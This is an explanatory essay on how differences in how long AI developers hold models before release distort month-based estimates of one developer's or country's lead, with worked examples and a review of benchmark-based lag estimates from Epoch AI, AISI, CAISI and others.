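# How unequal release delays distort estimates of the lead between AI developers

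## What a lead in months means, and what happens between training and release

Companies that build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, compete on capability, and observers usually measure one company's lead over another in time. When one developer releases a model and another later releases one that scores about as well on the same tests, the lead is the time between the two releases. The developer that reaches a level of capability first is the leader, and the one that reaches it later is the follower. Either can be a group of developers, such as all those in one country. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

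Suppose a follower releases a model four months after the leader releases a comparable one. The follower is four months behind only if both developers waited equally long between having the model and releasing it. Outsiders can see when a model became available, but they mostly can't see when it first worked. If the leader kept its model in-house for half a year and the follower released its own within a week, the release dates would understate the leader's lead by almost six months.

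The size of the lead matters because people now use it to argue about how fast AI should advance. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers and AI leaders took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he says that democratic countries acting alone can slow down only by as much as the US leads, or projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. A year or two is already more than Epoch AI's seven-month average, so under this rule a difference of a few months matters a good deal. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI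 policy institute GovAI, replies to Amodei that nobody says how large a lead is enough. She asked people in Washington and got no clear answer; judging by the policies they favour, she thinks their implicit answer is that larger is always better. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump rejects any slowdown because he says the US must not lose its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that months are the right unit because he thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI.

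### From training run to release

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a model that has learned a lot but is awkward to use. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a program can check the result. During training, the developer saves copies of the network, called snapshots, and can test any of them.

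The steps between training and release vary, and Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before staff could use it widely, which it had never done before. Internal use of a first early version began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic ran its own safety tests and also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, to examine cyberattacks, loss of control and other dangers. By 7 April, the date of the card and six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic had offered the model to a limited set of partner organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Access limited to selected outside organisations is called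 a restricted preview. Anthropic decided against general access, which would normally come next, largely because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

Some developers go beyond general access and publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, as files anyone can download.

The stages overlap, and a model can stop at any of them. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) uses "internal deployment" for a developer's use of its own model within the company, and notes that this can be temporary or permanent. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, while other models may never be released. Internal use can also begin before training ends. Pistillo cites Anthropic's account that staff used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training.

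This makes it hard to say when a model was finished. The end of pre-training has become a poor marker. Qian cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic combined fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%. A model that has only been pre-trained may now be much less capable than the eventual product. The start of internal use is a better marker, but the model can still change after that date. Anthropic's published results for Mythos Preview come from the final snapshot unless the company notes otherwise, whereas staff began using an early version in February. Dating the published results to 24 February assumes that the early version was already about as good.

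The release date can be ambiguous too. Epoch AI records two dates for each model in its data, one for publication and one for the release of the particular version it tested. These dates are the same or nearly the same for most models, but they are seven weeks apart for xAI's Grok 3 and almost four months apart for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025). The gap for o3 is as long as the entire lead in the question above. A single model can also come in more than one form. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model, so an analyst has to decide which one counts before assigning a release date.

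### Capability dates, release dates and the two leads

An invented example helps define the terms. A developer called Alder is the first to reach a capability level, meaning a certain score on a certain set of tests. Alder finishes pre-training on 10 January. A snapshot first reaches the level on 1 March, and staff start using it a week later. Training ends with a final snapshot on 20 April. Selected partners get a restricted preview on 1 May, and general access opens on 1 July.

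The capability date is the date on which a developer first has a working model at the level, whether or not outsiders can use it. For Alder that is 1 March. The release date is the date on which outsiders can first use the model. When access comes in stages, the release date has to specify the stage, which for Alder gives 1 May for the preview and 1 July for general access. The holding period runs from the capability date to the release date, so Alder held its model for two months before the preview and four before general access. Counting from the final snapshot instead would reduce the second figure to about ten weeks. Either figure is a valid answer to "how long did Alder hold the model?", but a comparison that used one starting point for Alder and the other for a rival would be misleading.

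Now add a follower, Birch, which reaches the same level on 1 October and opens general access on 1 November.

| | Alder (leader) | Birch (follower) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability date | 1 March | 1 October | 7 months: the true lead |
| Release date (general access) | 1 July | 1 November | 4 months: the measured lead |
| Holding period | 4 months | 1 month | 3 months |

The true lead is the follower's capability date minus the leader's, and the measured lead is the follower's release date minus the leader's, both at the same capability level. Birch's customers got this level of capability four months after Alder's did, but Birch itself reached it seven months after Alder. The two figures differ by three months because Alder held its model three months longer than Birch did before release. If Birch had held its model longer than Alder, the measured lead would have overstated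 the true lead.

A customer choosing a supplier may need only the measured lead. Amodei's rule depends on the true lead, because he is worried about who pulls ahead in development. A government applying the rule to Alder and Birch using release dates would think there was room for four months of slowdown, when the leader was actually seven months ahead.

On any given day, the public frontier is the most capable model that outsiders can use, and the internal frontier is the most capable model that any developer has, released or not. On 15 April in the example, the internal frontier is Alder's new model, assuming nobody has a better one, and the public frontier is an older, weaker model, quite possibly Alder's own last product. The two frontiers are the same on 1 July only if no developer, including Alder, has a stronger unreleased model by then. In the real case, Anthropic's staff were using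 an early version of Mythos Preview from late February 2026, and the company reports a "striking leap" on many tests over its previous frontier model, Opus 4.6.

Holding a model is easily confused with internal deployment and with pacing. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately count a model as internally deployed even if outsiders can use it too, so long as the developer also uses it for sensitive work such as AI research. A model can therefore stay internally deployed long after its holding period has ended. On pacing, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes a policy that restricts what developers can build with, such as their computing power, from one under which they keep building but hold each model longer for safety tests. Longer holding delays the release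 date but doesn't change the leader's own capability date, so in itself it slows only the public's view of progress.

Analysts who want capability dates use release dates instead, mostly because release dates are public and developers don't publish capability dates in any regular way. Charnock and colleagues find no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for information on how a developer has used a model, but neither specifies what information about internal deployments developers must disclose. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, because details about internal models could alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before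 release. The ChinaTalk article argues that using release dates probably makes Epoch AI's figure too small, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to publish quickly. It adds two months to the US lead to correct for this, which is a personal estimate but the right kind of adjustment.

### Closed models, open-weight models and the two countries

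Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, either an app or an API (an interface through which other companies' software can call the model). An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download, adapt and run on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the files, so it can give access to ten partners one month and everyone the next, or withdraw access later. Once thousands of people have copied an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall it.

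An open-weight model can have more than one release date. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By the next day Axios had reported its rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, but Moonshot planned to release the weights on 27 July. For those eleven days K3 was in practice a closed model. The gap is small compared with a holding period of several months, though it would matter to anyone who wanted to run the model independently.

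Most of the leading American models are closed, while most of the leading Chinese ones are open-weight. In Epoch AI's data, all the models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, three of the main Chinese developers, are open-weight where an access type is listed. The Chinese exceptions are two Alibaba models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen Plus, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an exception among the American models. A comparison of the two countries therefore uses largely the same models as a comparison of closed and open-weight developers, and some studies combine the two comparisons. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute compares Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models. Epoch AI also publishes a lag for open-weight models as a group, which has averaged four months since January 2026. This doesn't show a fall from the seven-month lag for China, because that average goes back to 2023.

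This overlap makes the US–China lead hard to interpret. If closed developers hold their models longer than open-weight developers do, for whatever reason, the estimated lead between the countries already includes that difference, which can be mistaken for an effect of nationality. The natural way to separate the two effects is to study the exceptions, American open-weight models and closed Chinese ones, but they are of limited use. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, gpt-oss-120b scores about 140 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because gpt-oss-120b was well short of OpenAI's best model, its release history is weak evidence of how long OpenAI holds a model at the frontier. Qwen3-Max, a closed Chinese model, is a better test because it scores about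 145, level with the strongest Chinese open-weight models of that autumn, but it is one model from one company.

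## When hidden delays cancel out and when they do not

A release date is a capability date plus a holding period. This holds for both developers, so subtracting the leader's release date from the follower's gives the difference in capability dates, which is the true lead, plus the difference in holding periods:

measured lead = true lead + follower's holding period − leader's holding period

Hidden delays cancel out when they are equal. If the true lead is seven months and both developers hold their models for four months, the measured lead is 7 + 4 − 4 = 7 months. If the leader holds for four months and the follower for one, as with Alder and Birch, the measured lead is 7 + 1 − 4 = 4 months. With the same true lead, a leader that holds for nine months against the follower's one will release a month after the follower and appear to be behind.

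Only the difference between the two developers' holding periods distorts the measured lead. If both held their models for two years before release, the measured lead would still be accurate. So a report that a company kept a model in-house for a long time doesn't show that estimates of its lead are wrong, unless one also knows how long its rival held its own.

An analyst who knows only one of the holding periods can still set a limit on the true lead. Because a holding period can't be negative, the true lead is at most the measured lead plus the leader's holding period, and at least the measured lead minus the follower's. If the measured lead is four months and the leader held its model for four months, the true lead is at most eight months. It is exactly eight only if the follower released its model on the day the model first worked.

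Even when the delays cancel, the estimated lead is out of date. If each developer holds its models for four months before release, outsiders see the race as it stood four months ago and miss any change in the lead since then. The calculation also treats the true lead as fixed, although a long hold by the leader could lengthen it if followers learn from released models.

### What has to be equal

Hidden delays cancel out only if both developers' holding periods are equal at the capability level being compared; equal averages are not enough. Suppose the leader holds routine upgrades for one month and models with alarming new abilities for seven, while the follower holds everything for four. If the leader releases equal numbers of each kind, both developers average four months. If the true lead is seven months at every level, the measured lead is ten months for the routine upgrades and four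 for the alarming models. The average across all levels is correct, but the measured lead is three months too low for the newest and strongest models, which are the ones most people who ask about the lead want to know about.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives some reason to expect this pattern. It analyzes the choice between restricting and releasing a model that could help both attackers and defenders, starting from the premise that withholding delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability. A follower often reaches a level when the leader's model is already on sale, so it would prevent less harm by waiting than the leader did. Commey doesn't apply the argument to leads between developers, but the argument suggests that holding periods differ most at the levels where the leader was most worried.

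The leader also holds back its model at a given capability level months before the follower has one to hold back. If all developers are shortening their holds, the leader's hold will be longer than the follower's, even if all developers' holds are equally long at any given time.

Analysts also need to date both models by the same stage of release. Commey compares when developers published the weights of five models. OpenAI published the weights of the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, 264 days after announcing it, while the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day of the announcement. The fifth model, Kimi K3, was available through hosted access eleven days before its weights were published. An analyst who dated K3 by its weights and an American closed model by hosted access would add those eleven days to the American lead. A similar mismatch with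 GPT-2 could distort the estimate by almost nine months. Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: announcement, hosted access, publication of the weights, and when a particular kind of user can run it. The last can come much later, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerator chips for running K3.

Claude Mythos Preview is harder to date because only selected partners had access. scaling01 knew that Anthropic's staff had a version from 24 February 2026 but dated the model to 7 April, when the restricted preview began, because the internal dates of the other models are unknown. That was sensible, because comparing the leader's capability date with the follower's release date gives the true lead plus the follower's holding period, which is neither the true lead nor the lead between releases. If the follower releases almost at once, though, the result is close to the true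 lead, and the leader's capability date is the only hidden date needed. Even so, 7 April is the date of a restricted preview, whereas the Chinese models in the comparison were open to everyone. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, which is 11 months after the preview began and more than 12 months after Anthropic's staff began using the model.

### Equal averages still leave noise

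Suppose both developers hold their models for four months on average at every level, but individual holds vary independently with a standard deviation of two months. The variances add, so the difference between the holds has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 months. If the differences follow a bell curve and the true lead is seven months, the observed lead will fall between about 4.2 and 9.8 months two-thirds of the time. If the true lead is two months, the follower will release first in roughly one comparison in four.

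Epoch AI's estimates of the American lead over China range from four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Some of that spread could come from variation in release delays rather than changes in the actual lead, but the release dates alone aren't enough to tell how much.

Averaging reduces noise. Over eight independent comparisons, the standard deviation of the average falls to one month. But averaging does not remove a consistent difference in release delays. If the leader always holds its models three months longer than the follower, the average estimated lead will be three months too low, even over eighty comparisons.

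### Several leaders

So far there has been one leader and one follower. Now suppose two labs in the same country are near the frontier, and a third lab in another country follows. All three reach the same capability level.

| | Capability date | Holding period | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab X | month 0 | 6 months | month 6 |
| Lab Y | month 2 | 1 month | month 3 |
| Lab Z (the follower) | month 9 | 1 month | month 10 |

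Suppose the first country has two labs, X and Y. X reaches a capability level at month 0 and releases its model at month 6, while Y reaches the level at month 2 and releases its model at month 3. Going by release dates, Y appears to lead X by three months, although X reached the level two months before Y. The country's effective holding period is three months, because it had the capability from month 0 and the public frontier reached that level at month 3, even though X held its model for six months and Y held its model for one.

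The effective holding period is the figure to use when comparing the two countries. The measured lead over Z is 10 − 3 = 7 months. Adding the effective holding period of three months and subtracting Z's one month gives the true lead of nine months. Using X's six-month hold instead would give 12 months, and using the average of X's and Y's holds would give 9.5, both too high.

The effective holding period can never be longer than the hold of whichever lab got there first, because a rival can only bring the public date forward. Commey uses similar arithmetic for people who might obtain a capability by several routes, such as developing it themselves, stealing it or using a competitor's release. They get it by whichever route is fastest, so if each of two independent routes would take a year on average, with a constant chance of success at every moment, the expected wait is six months. By analogy,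 each extra lab near the frontier shortens the expected wait before somebody releases, and one cautious lab can't hold back the public frontier on its own.

Something like this may have happened in the spring of 2026. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out on 23 April, at about 159. Their margins of error overlap heavily. If the two models are equally capable and Anthropic's early version was already that good, the effective American hold at this level lasted about two months, however long Mythos Preview itself stayed restricted.

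The same reasoning applies to models that a developer never releases. If a lab reaches a level at month 0 with an unreleased model, and at month 5 starts selling a successor that is at least as good, it held that level back for five months. Epoch AI says its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too small, partly because leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models.

### Converting months into points

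Some comparisons give the gap on a given day in points on a capability index. At about 15 ECI points of progress a year, each month of difference in release delay changes that gap by 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25 points. The three-month difference between Alder and Birch therefore changes it by 3.75 points. This nearly halves the measured lead, yet it is smaller than the uncertainty about a single model, since Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5's score runs from about 146 to 158.

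Fifteen points a year is a round figure. scaling01's trend lines give 13.8 points a year for Moonshot, 14.3 for OpenAI, 16.2 for Z.ai and 25 for Anthropic, though Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 without Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models is roughly consistent with this figure if an open-weight model must have the higher score to count as having caught up. Under that rule, the lag was six months. The average gap was 8 points, which works out to 1.33 points a month, or 16 a year. Epoch AI also reported an average lag of four months, which would imply two points a month, but it used a more lenient rule that counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better.

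Points from different editions of the index aren't comparable. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI described a gap of around 7 points as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5, but in its later table those two models are less than 3 points apart.

Equal holding periods cancel out exactly when the lead is measured in months at a fixed capability level, but not when it is measured in points and the developers progress at different rates. Suppose Anthropic and Moonshot each hold their models for four months and improve at scaling01's rates of 18.1 and 13.8 points a year, respectively. Anthropic then has about 6 points of unreleased progress and Moonshot 4.6, so the public gap on any given day is about 1.4 points smaller than the real one.

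### The case for cancellation

Release dates can give a good estimate of the lead even when holding periods differ somewhat. If competition forces every developer to release within six weeks, differences in holding periods can distort a measured lead of seven months by at most six weeks. This argument is better than claiming that all developers behave alike, and some evidence supports it.

Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, think that AI companies now release models fairly quickly after training and testing them, largely because of competition. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after pre-training ended, and Buck and Anders doubt that it could hold back a leading model for that long today. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical paper on safety testing, gives a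 reason why holding periods might converge. Developers that can guess when their rivals will release have a soft deadline, which pushes them to keep testing short and predictable. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), such a race leads all companies to invest less in safety than they would like and leaves them in similar relative positions. If every company cuts testing by a month, safety suffers but the measured lead stays the same.

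Developers in both countries also have checks to complete. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects public information on how long outside testers had access to American models before launch. An AI model compiled the list, and its author only spot-checked it. The testing organisation METR had about a week each with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The longest documented access among recent models was the four weeks METR had before the launch of GPT-5. Commey notes that in China, public services that could influence public opinion must complete security assessments and file details of their algorithms. This doesn't show that the total delays are equal, because the American figures cover only outside testing and the Chinese duties apply to public services within the country.

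The argument from competition works best for developers that are close together. Buck and Anders expect that a company confident of being well ahead would feel less pressure to release. Holding periods would then grow with the true lead, and large leads would look smaller than they are. In the extreme case, a leader releases each model two months before it expects the follower to match it. It then holds for five months if its true lead is seven months, and for ten if its true lead is 12. If the follower holds for one month, the measured lead is three months in both cases, so the true lead can't be inferred from release dates. Nobody has shown that any developer does this, but a milder version would still cause the largest leads to be underestimated the most.

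Delaying release can also benefit a firm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that might agree to slow down. In the model, a firm's internal capabilities become visible and start to earn money only after a lag. A longer lag lets the firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. Delay therefore costs a firm revenue but hides its progress from rivals, so competition can encourage either faster or slower release. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected public release. Three thought it would vary by company. These are only expectations, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that competition will force every lab to release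 quickly.

Direct evidence on today's models also suggests that developers hold them for unequal periods before release. *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, a late-2025 post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says Chinese labs release their models "way faster". It guesses that Anthropic is the slowest, sometimes taking months, with OpenAI in between, and adds that quick release makes a model look better when the whole field is moving fast. These are one observer's impressions. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives firmer and more recent examples, all of them American. Anthropic had still not released Mythos to the public four months after internal use began, and the US government had restricted the deployment of Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. Delays like these lengthen the leader's holding period but not a Chinese follower's. scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing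 could add a month to the gap, or 1.25 points.

It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that hidden delays cancel out between two closed American labs in close competition. This assumption is poor for estimating the American lead over China, because the developers face different rules and the leader may be far enough ahead to wait before releasing a model.

Testing whether the delays cancel would require pairs of holding periods, one from the leader and one from the follower at the same capability level, with both releases dated by the same stage. The delays cancel if the differences within pairs centre on zero, but not if the leader's hold is usually longer. With the noise assumed above and a threshold of two standard errors, about four pairs would be enough to detect a consistent difference of three months. Detecting a difference of one month would take 32 pairs, which is probably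 more than frontier releases will provide for years.

Partial evidence is easier to find. Outside testers can't have a model before its developer does, so the developer must have held it for at least as long as the testers had it before release, provided that the version they tested was about as capable as the released one. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, so OpenAI held the model for at least four weeks. A minimum for the leader doesn't show how long the follower held its own model.

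Better disclosure would help if it covered the right models. Charnock and colleagues want to reserve the term "unreleased models" for models available only, or almost only, inside the company, because "internally deployed" also covers models already on sale. A list of internally deployed models wouldn't reveal any holding periods unless it also gave the date each model first worked and its scores at that time on tests also used for other developers' models.

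## How benchmark studies turn scores and release dates into months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and estimates of how far it trailed the best American models range from about two months to about eight. The estimates all use that release date, but they differ because analysts use different tests, different rules for deciding when two models are level, and different dates to count from. Holding periods affect an estimate only through its dates, so a correction for release delay has to fit the estimate's dating rule and can't correct flaws in the tests.

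### From many benchmarks to one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Newer benchmarks are usually harder, and testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, so raw percentages from different benchmarks are a poor guide to which model is better. Statisticians can link two benchmarks using models tested on both. If several models score about 80% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, a statistician can work out how much harder the new one is, and then put a model tested on only one of them on the same scale as the others.

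Item response theory, a method from exam research, does this by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple version in which AI models are the students:

probability of solving a task = σ(model's capability − task's difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, giving 50% when capability equals difficulty and approaching 100% as capability rises further above difficulty. CAISI fits capabilities and difficulties to the record of successes and failures, then reports capability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scores 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 therefore has odds of 3^(460/200), or about 12.5 to 1, which is a 93% chance of success.

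Epoch AI's index, the ECI, rests on the same idea, but it uses a model's overall score on each benchmark rather than its result on each task. Each benchmark has a difficulty and also a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve:

expected score on a benchmark = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Epoch AI sets the units of its capability scale by fixing the scores of two reference models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between them. The units have to be chosen this way because benchmark scores alone don't determine them. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds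 to about 26 days of progress.

Epoch AI uses a bootstrap to estimate how much a model's score depends on which benchmark results are available. It randomly resamples the benchmark scores, so that some count more than once and others not at all, and estimates the index again. Repeating this many times gives each model a range of possible scores. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the range is 148.4 to 159.3, a width equivalent to about nine months of frontier progress. Comparisons between models are less uncertain than individual scores, because a sample that raises one model's score often raises its neighbours' scores too.

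### Counting back from the follower's best model

Most of these studies measure a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the best public model was only as good as the follower's best model is now. A forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which has to be forecast. For example, scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027. The two gaps are equal only if the lead stays constant.

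Epoch AI calculated the backward-looking gap between open-weight and closed models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The gap is the time from that date to the day being measured, and the published lag is the average of these daily gaps.

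Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. The frontier had stood at about 150 since GPT-5, and it passed K2.6's level when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, on 18 November 2025. Going by these scores alone, K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out. The gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases a higher-scoring model. By 28 May, the data still included no higher-scoring open-weight model, so the gap was more than six months.

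Small differences in score can change the estimated lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, an open-weight model released on 7 April, scores 149.94, which is 0.06 points below GPT-5. If an open-weight model has to beat a closed one outright to catch up, GLM-5.1 has not caught up with GPT-5, and the lag is counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025. The open-weight lag would then have been more than eight months on 19 April and five months the next day, when K2.6 came out.

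Epoch AI softens these jumps with its bootstrap. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the random draws. The average lag is four months under this rule and six if the open-weight model must score higher. The lenient rule avoids treating a meaningless difference as a failure to catch up, but it also makes the follower look closer when data are poor, because noisy scores make it harder to show that the closed model is better. This bias most favors models with few test results.

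Epoch AI calculates the gap in points by subtracting the best open-weight score from the best overall score on each day, so the gap doesn't depend on a matching rule. It averages 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that interval converts to between six and a little over nine months, so even its lower end is longer than the headline four months.

An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave a headline lag of three months. The exact average was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), and the average gap in scores was 7 points (0 to 14). Epoch AI drew one line for the closed frontier and one for the open-weight frontier, then measured the horizontal distance between them at each score. Statistical ties again counted as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2 counted as level with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125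 against GPT-4's 126. At the other extreme, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The rise from three months to four is well within the earlier study's interval, and the two studies average over different things, so they are weak evidence that the gap grew.

Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models using data from 2023 to December 2025. It included models that led their own country at release, but dropped the first from each country because they probably weren't at the true frontier. For each day, it found the last time the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal, and measured the time since then. These gaps averaged seven months. The longest, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed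 GPT-4.

The seven-month Chinese lag is twice the 3.5 months that Epoch AI found for open-weight models over almost the same period, even though most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference comes from the American Llama models, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. The one-point tolerance is also worth less than a month, while a statistical tie can cover several. Finally, the China study averages over days and the earlier open-weight study averages over scores, so a long wait for a single model counts for more in the China study if it covers few points.

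### Estimates from other tests

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only skill in cyberattacks. AISI tested two candidates for the strongest open-weight model of their time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the first test, each model made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones suited to a technically minded novice to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

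AISI's second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for cyber skills. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than their results. AISI planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3.

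Another cyber estimate, from October 2026, gave a similar figure. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its publications on the subject, GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on a cyber version of the ECI and matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The list also includes a visual reasoning test on assembling IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

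CAISI evaluated V4 Pro on cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighting the five areas equally. It found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag is shorter, at about three to six months. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that V4 beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks and falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek infers the lag from these results but doesn't explain how it chose the dates. V4 came out four to five months after the two models it beats and about two months after the two that beat it, so the estimate is reasonable on DeepSeek's own scores. CAISI interprets DeepSeek's results more generously and thinks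 they would put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only two months behind.

An analyst can also work without an overall index. They divide each benchmark into thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measure how long after the first closed model an open-weight model crosses each one. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, so the gap is 4.3 months at every threshold where o1-preview was the first closed model to cross and R1 was the first open-weight model. The analyst dates each gap by when it closed, and leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model has crossed yet, because nobody knows how long those gaps will last.

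The threshold method is easy to follow but requires considerable judgement. If testers never ran the model that would have crossed a threshold first, the analyst has to notice this and discard the result. Some models also cross a threshold first because they happened to score above their real ability. Testers usually run more closed models, so closed models get more chances at a lucky early crossing, which makes their lead look longer than it is.

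| Estimate | Lag in months | How it compares scores | Where the count starts | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open v. closed, 2023–October 2025 | 3 (3.5 before rounding) | Distance between two ECI lines at each score; ties count | Closed frontier's release at that score | No adjustment |
| Epoch AI, open v. closed, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule | Best open-weight ECI score each day; ties count | Last day the frontier was not significantly better | Left out; Epoch AI warns that the lag may be too small |
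| Epoch AI, US v. China, 2023–2025 | 7 (range 4–14) | Best Chinese ECI score each day; one-point tolerance | Last day the US leader was no better | No adjustment |
| AISI, cyber | 4–7 | Similar results on tasks and simulated attacks | Release of the matching closed model | No adjustment |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | About 8 | Similar capability across five fields | Release of the matching US model | Publicly released models only |
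| *DeepSeek-V4* | 3–6 | Public reasoning benchmarks | Not specified | No adjustment |
| Threshold method, 17 benchmarks | 4–6 public, 8–10 private | First model past each threshold | Release of the first closed model past it | No adjustment |

### Whose holding period counts

The fourth column of the table matters most for release delays. Suppose a leader releases model A, which scores 100, at month 0 and finishes model B, which scores 110, at month 3. The leader can release B at month 4 or hold it until month 7. At month 8, a follower releases a model that scores 102.

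| At month 8 | B comes out at month 4 | B comes out at month 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the public frontier was last no better than the follower's model | 4 months | 1 month |
| Time since the release of A, the closest match | 8 months | 8 months |
| Time since the leader had a model at least as good as the follower's | 5 months | 5 months |

Epoch AI's daily count corresponds to the first row. It measures the lag from the date when the public frontier passes the follower's level. B is the model that passes it, so each extra month that the leader holds B back shortens the measured lag by a month. If the leader still hadn't released B at month 8, the follower would appear to be ahead.

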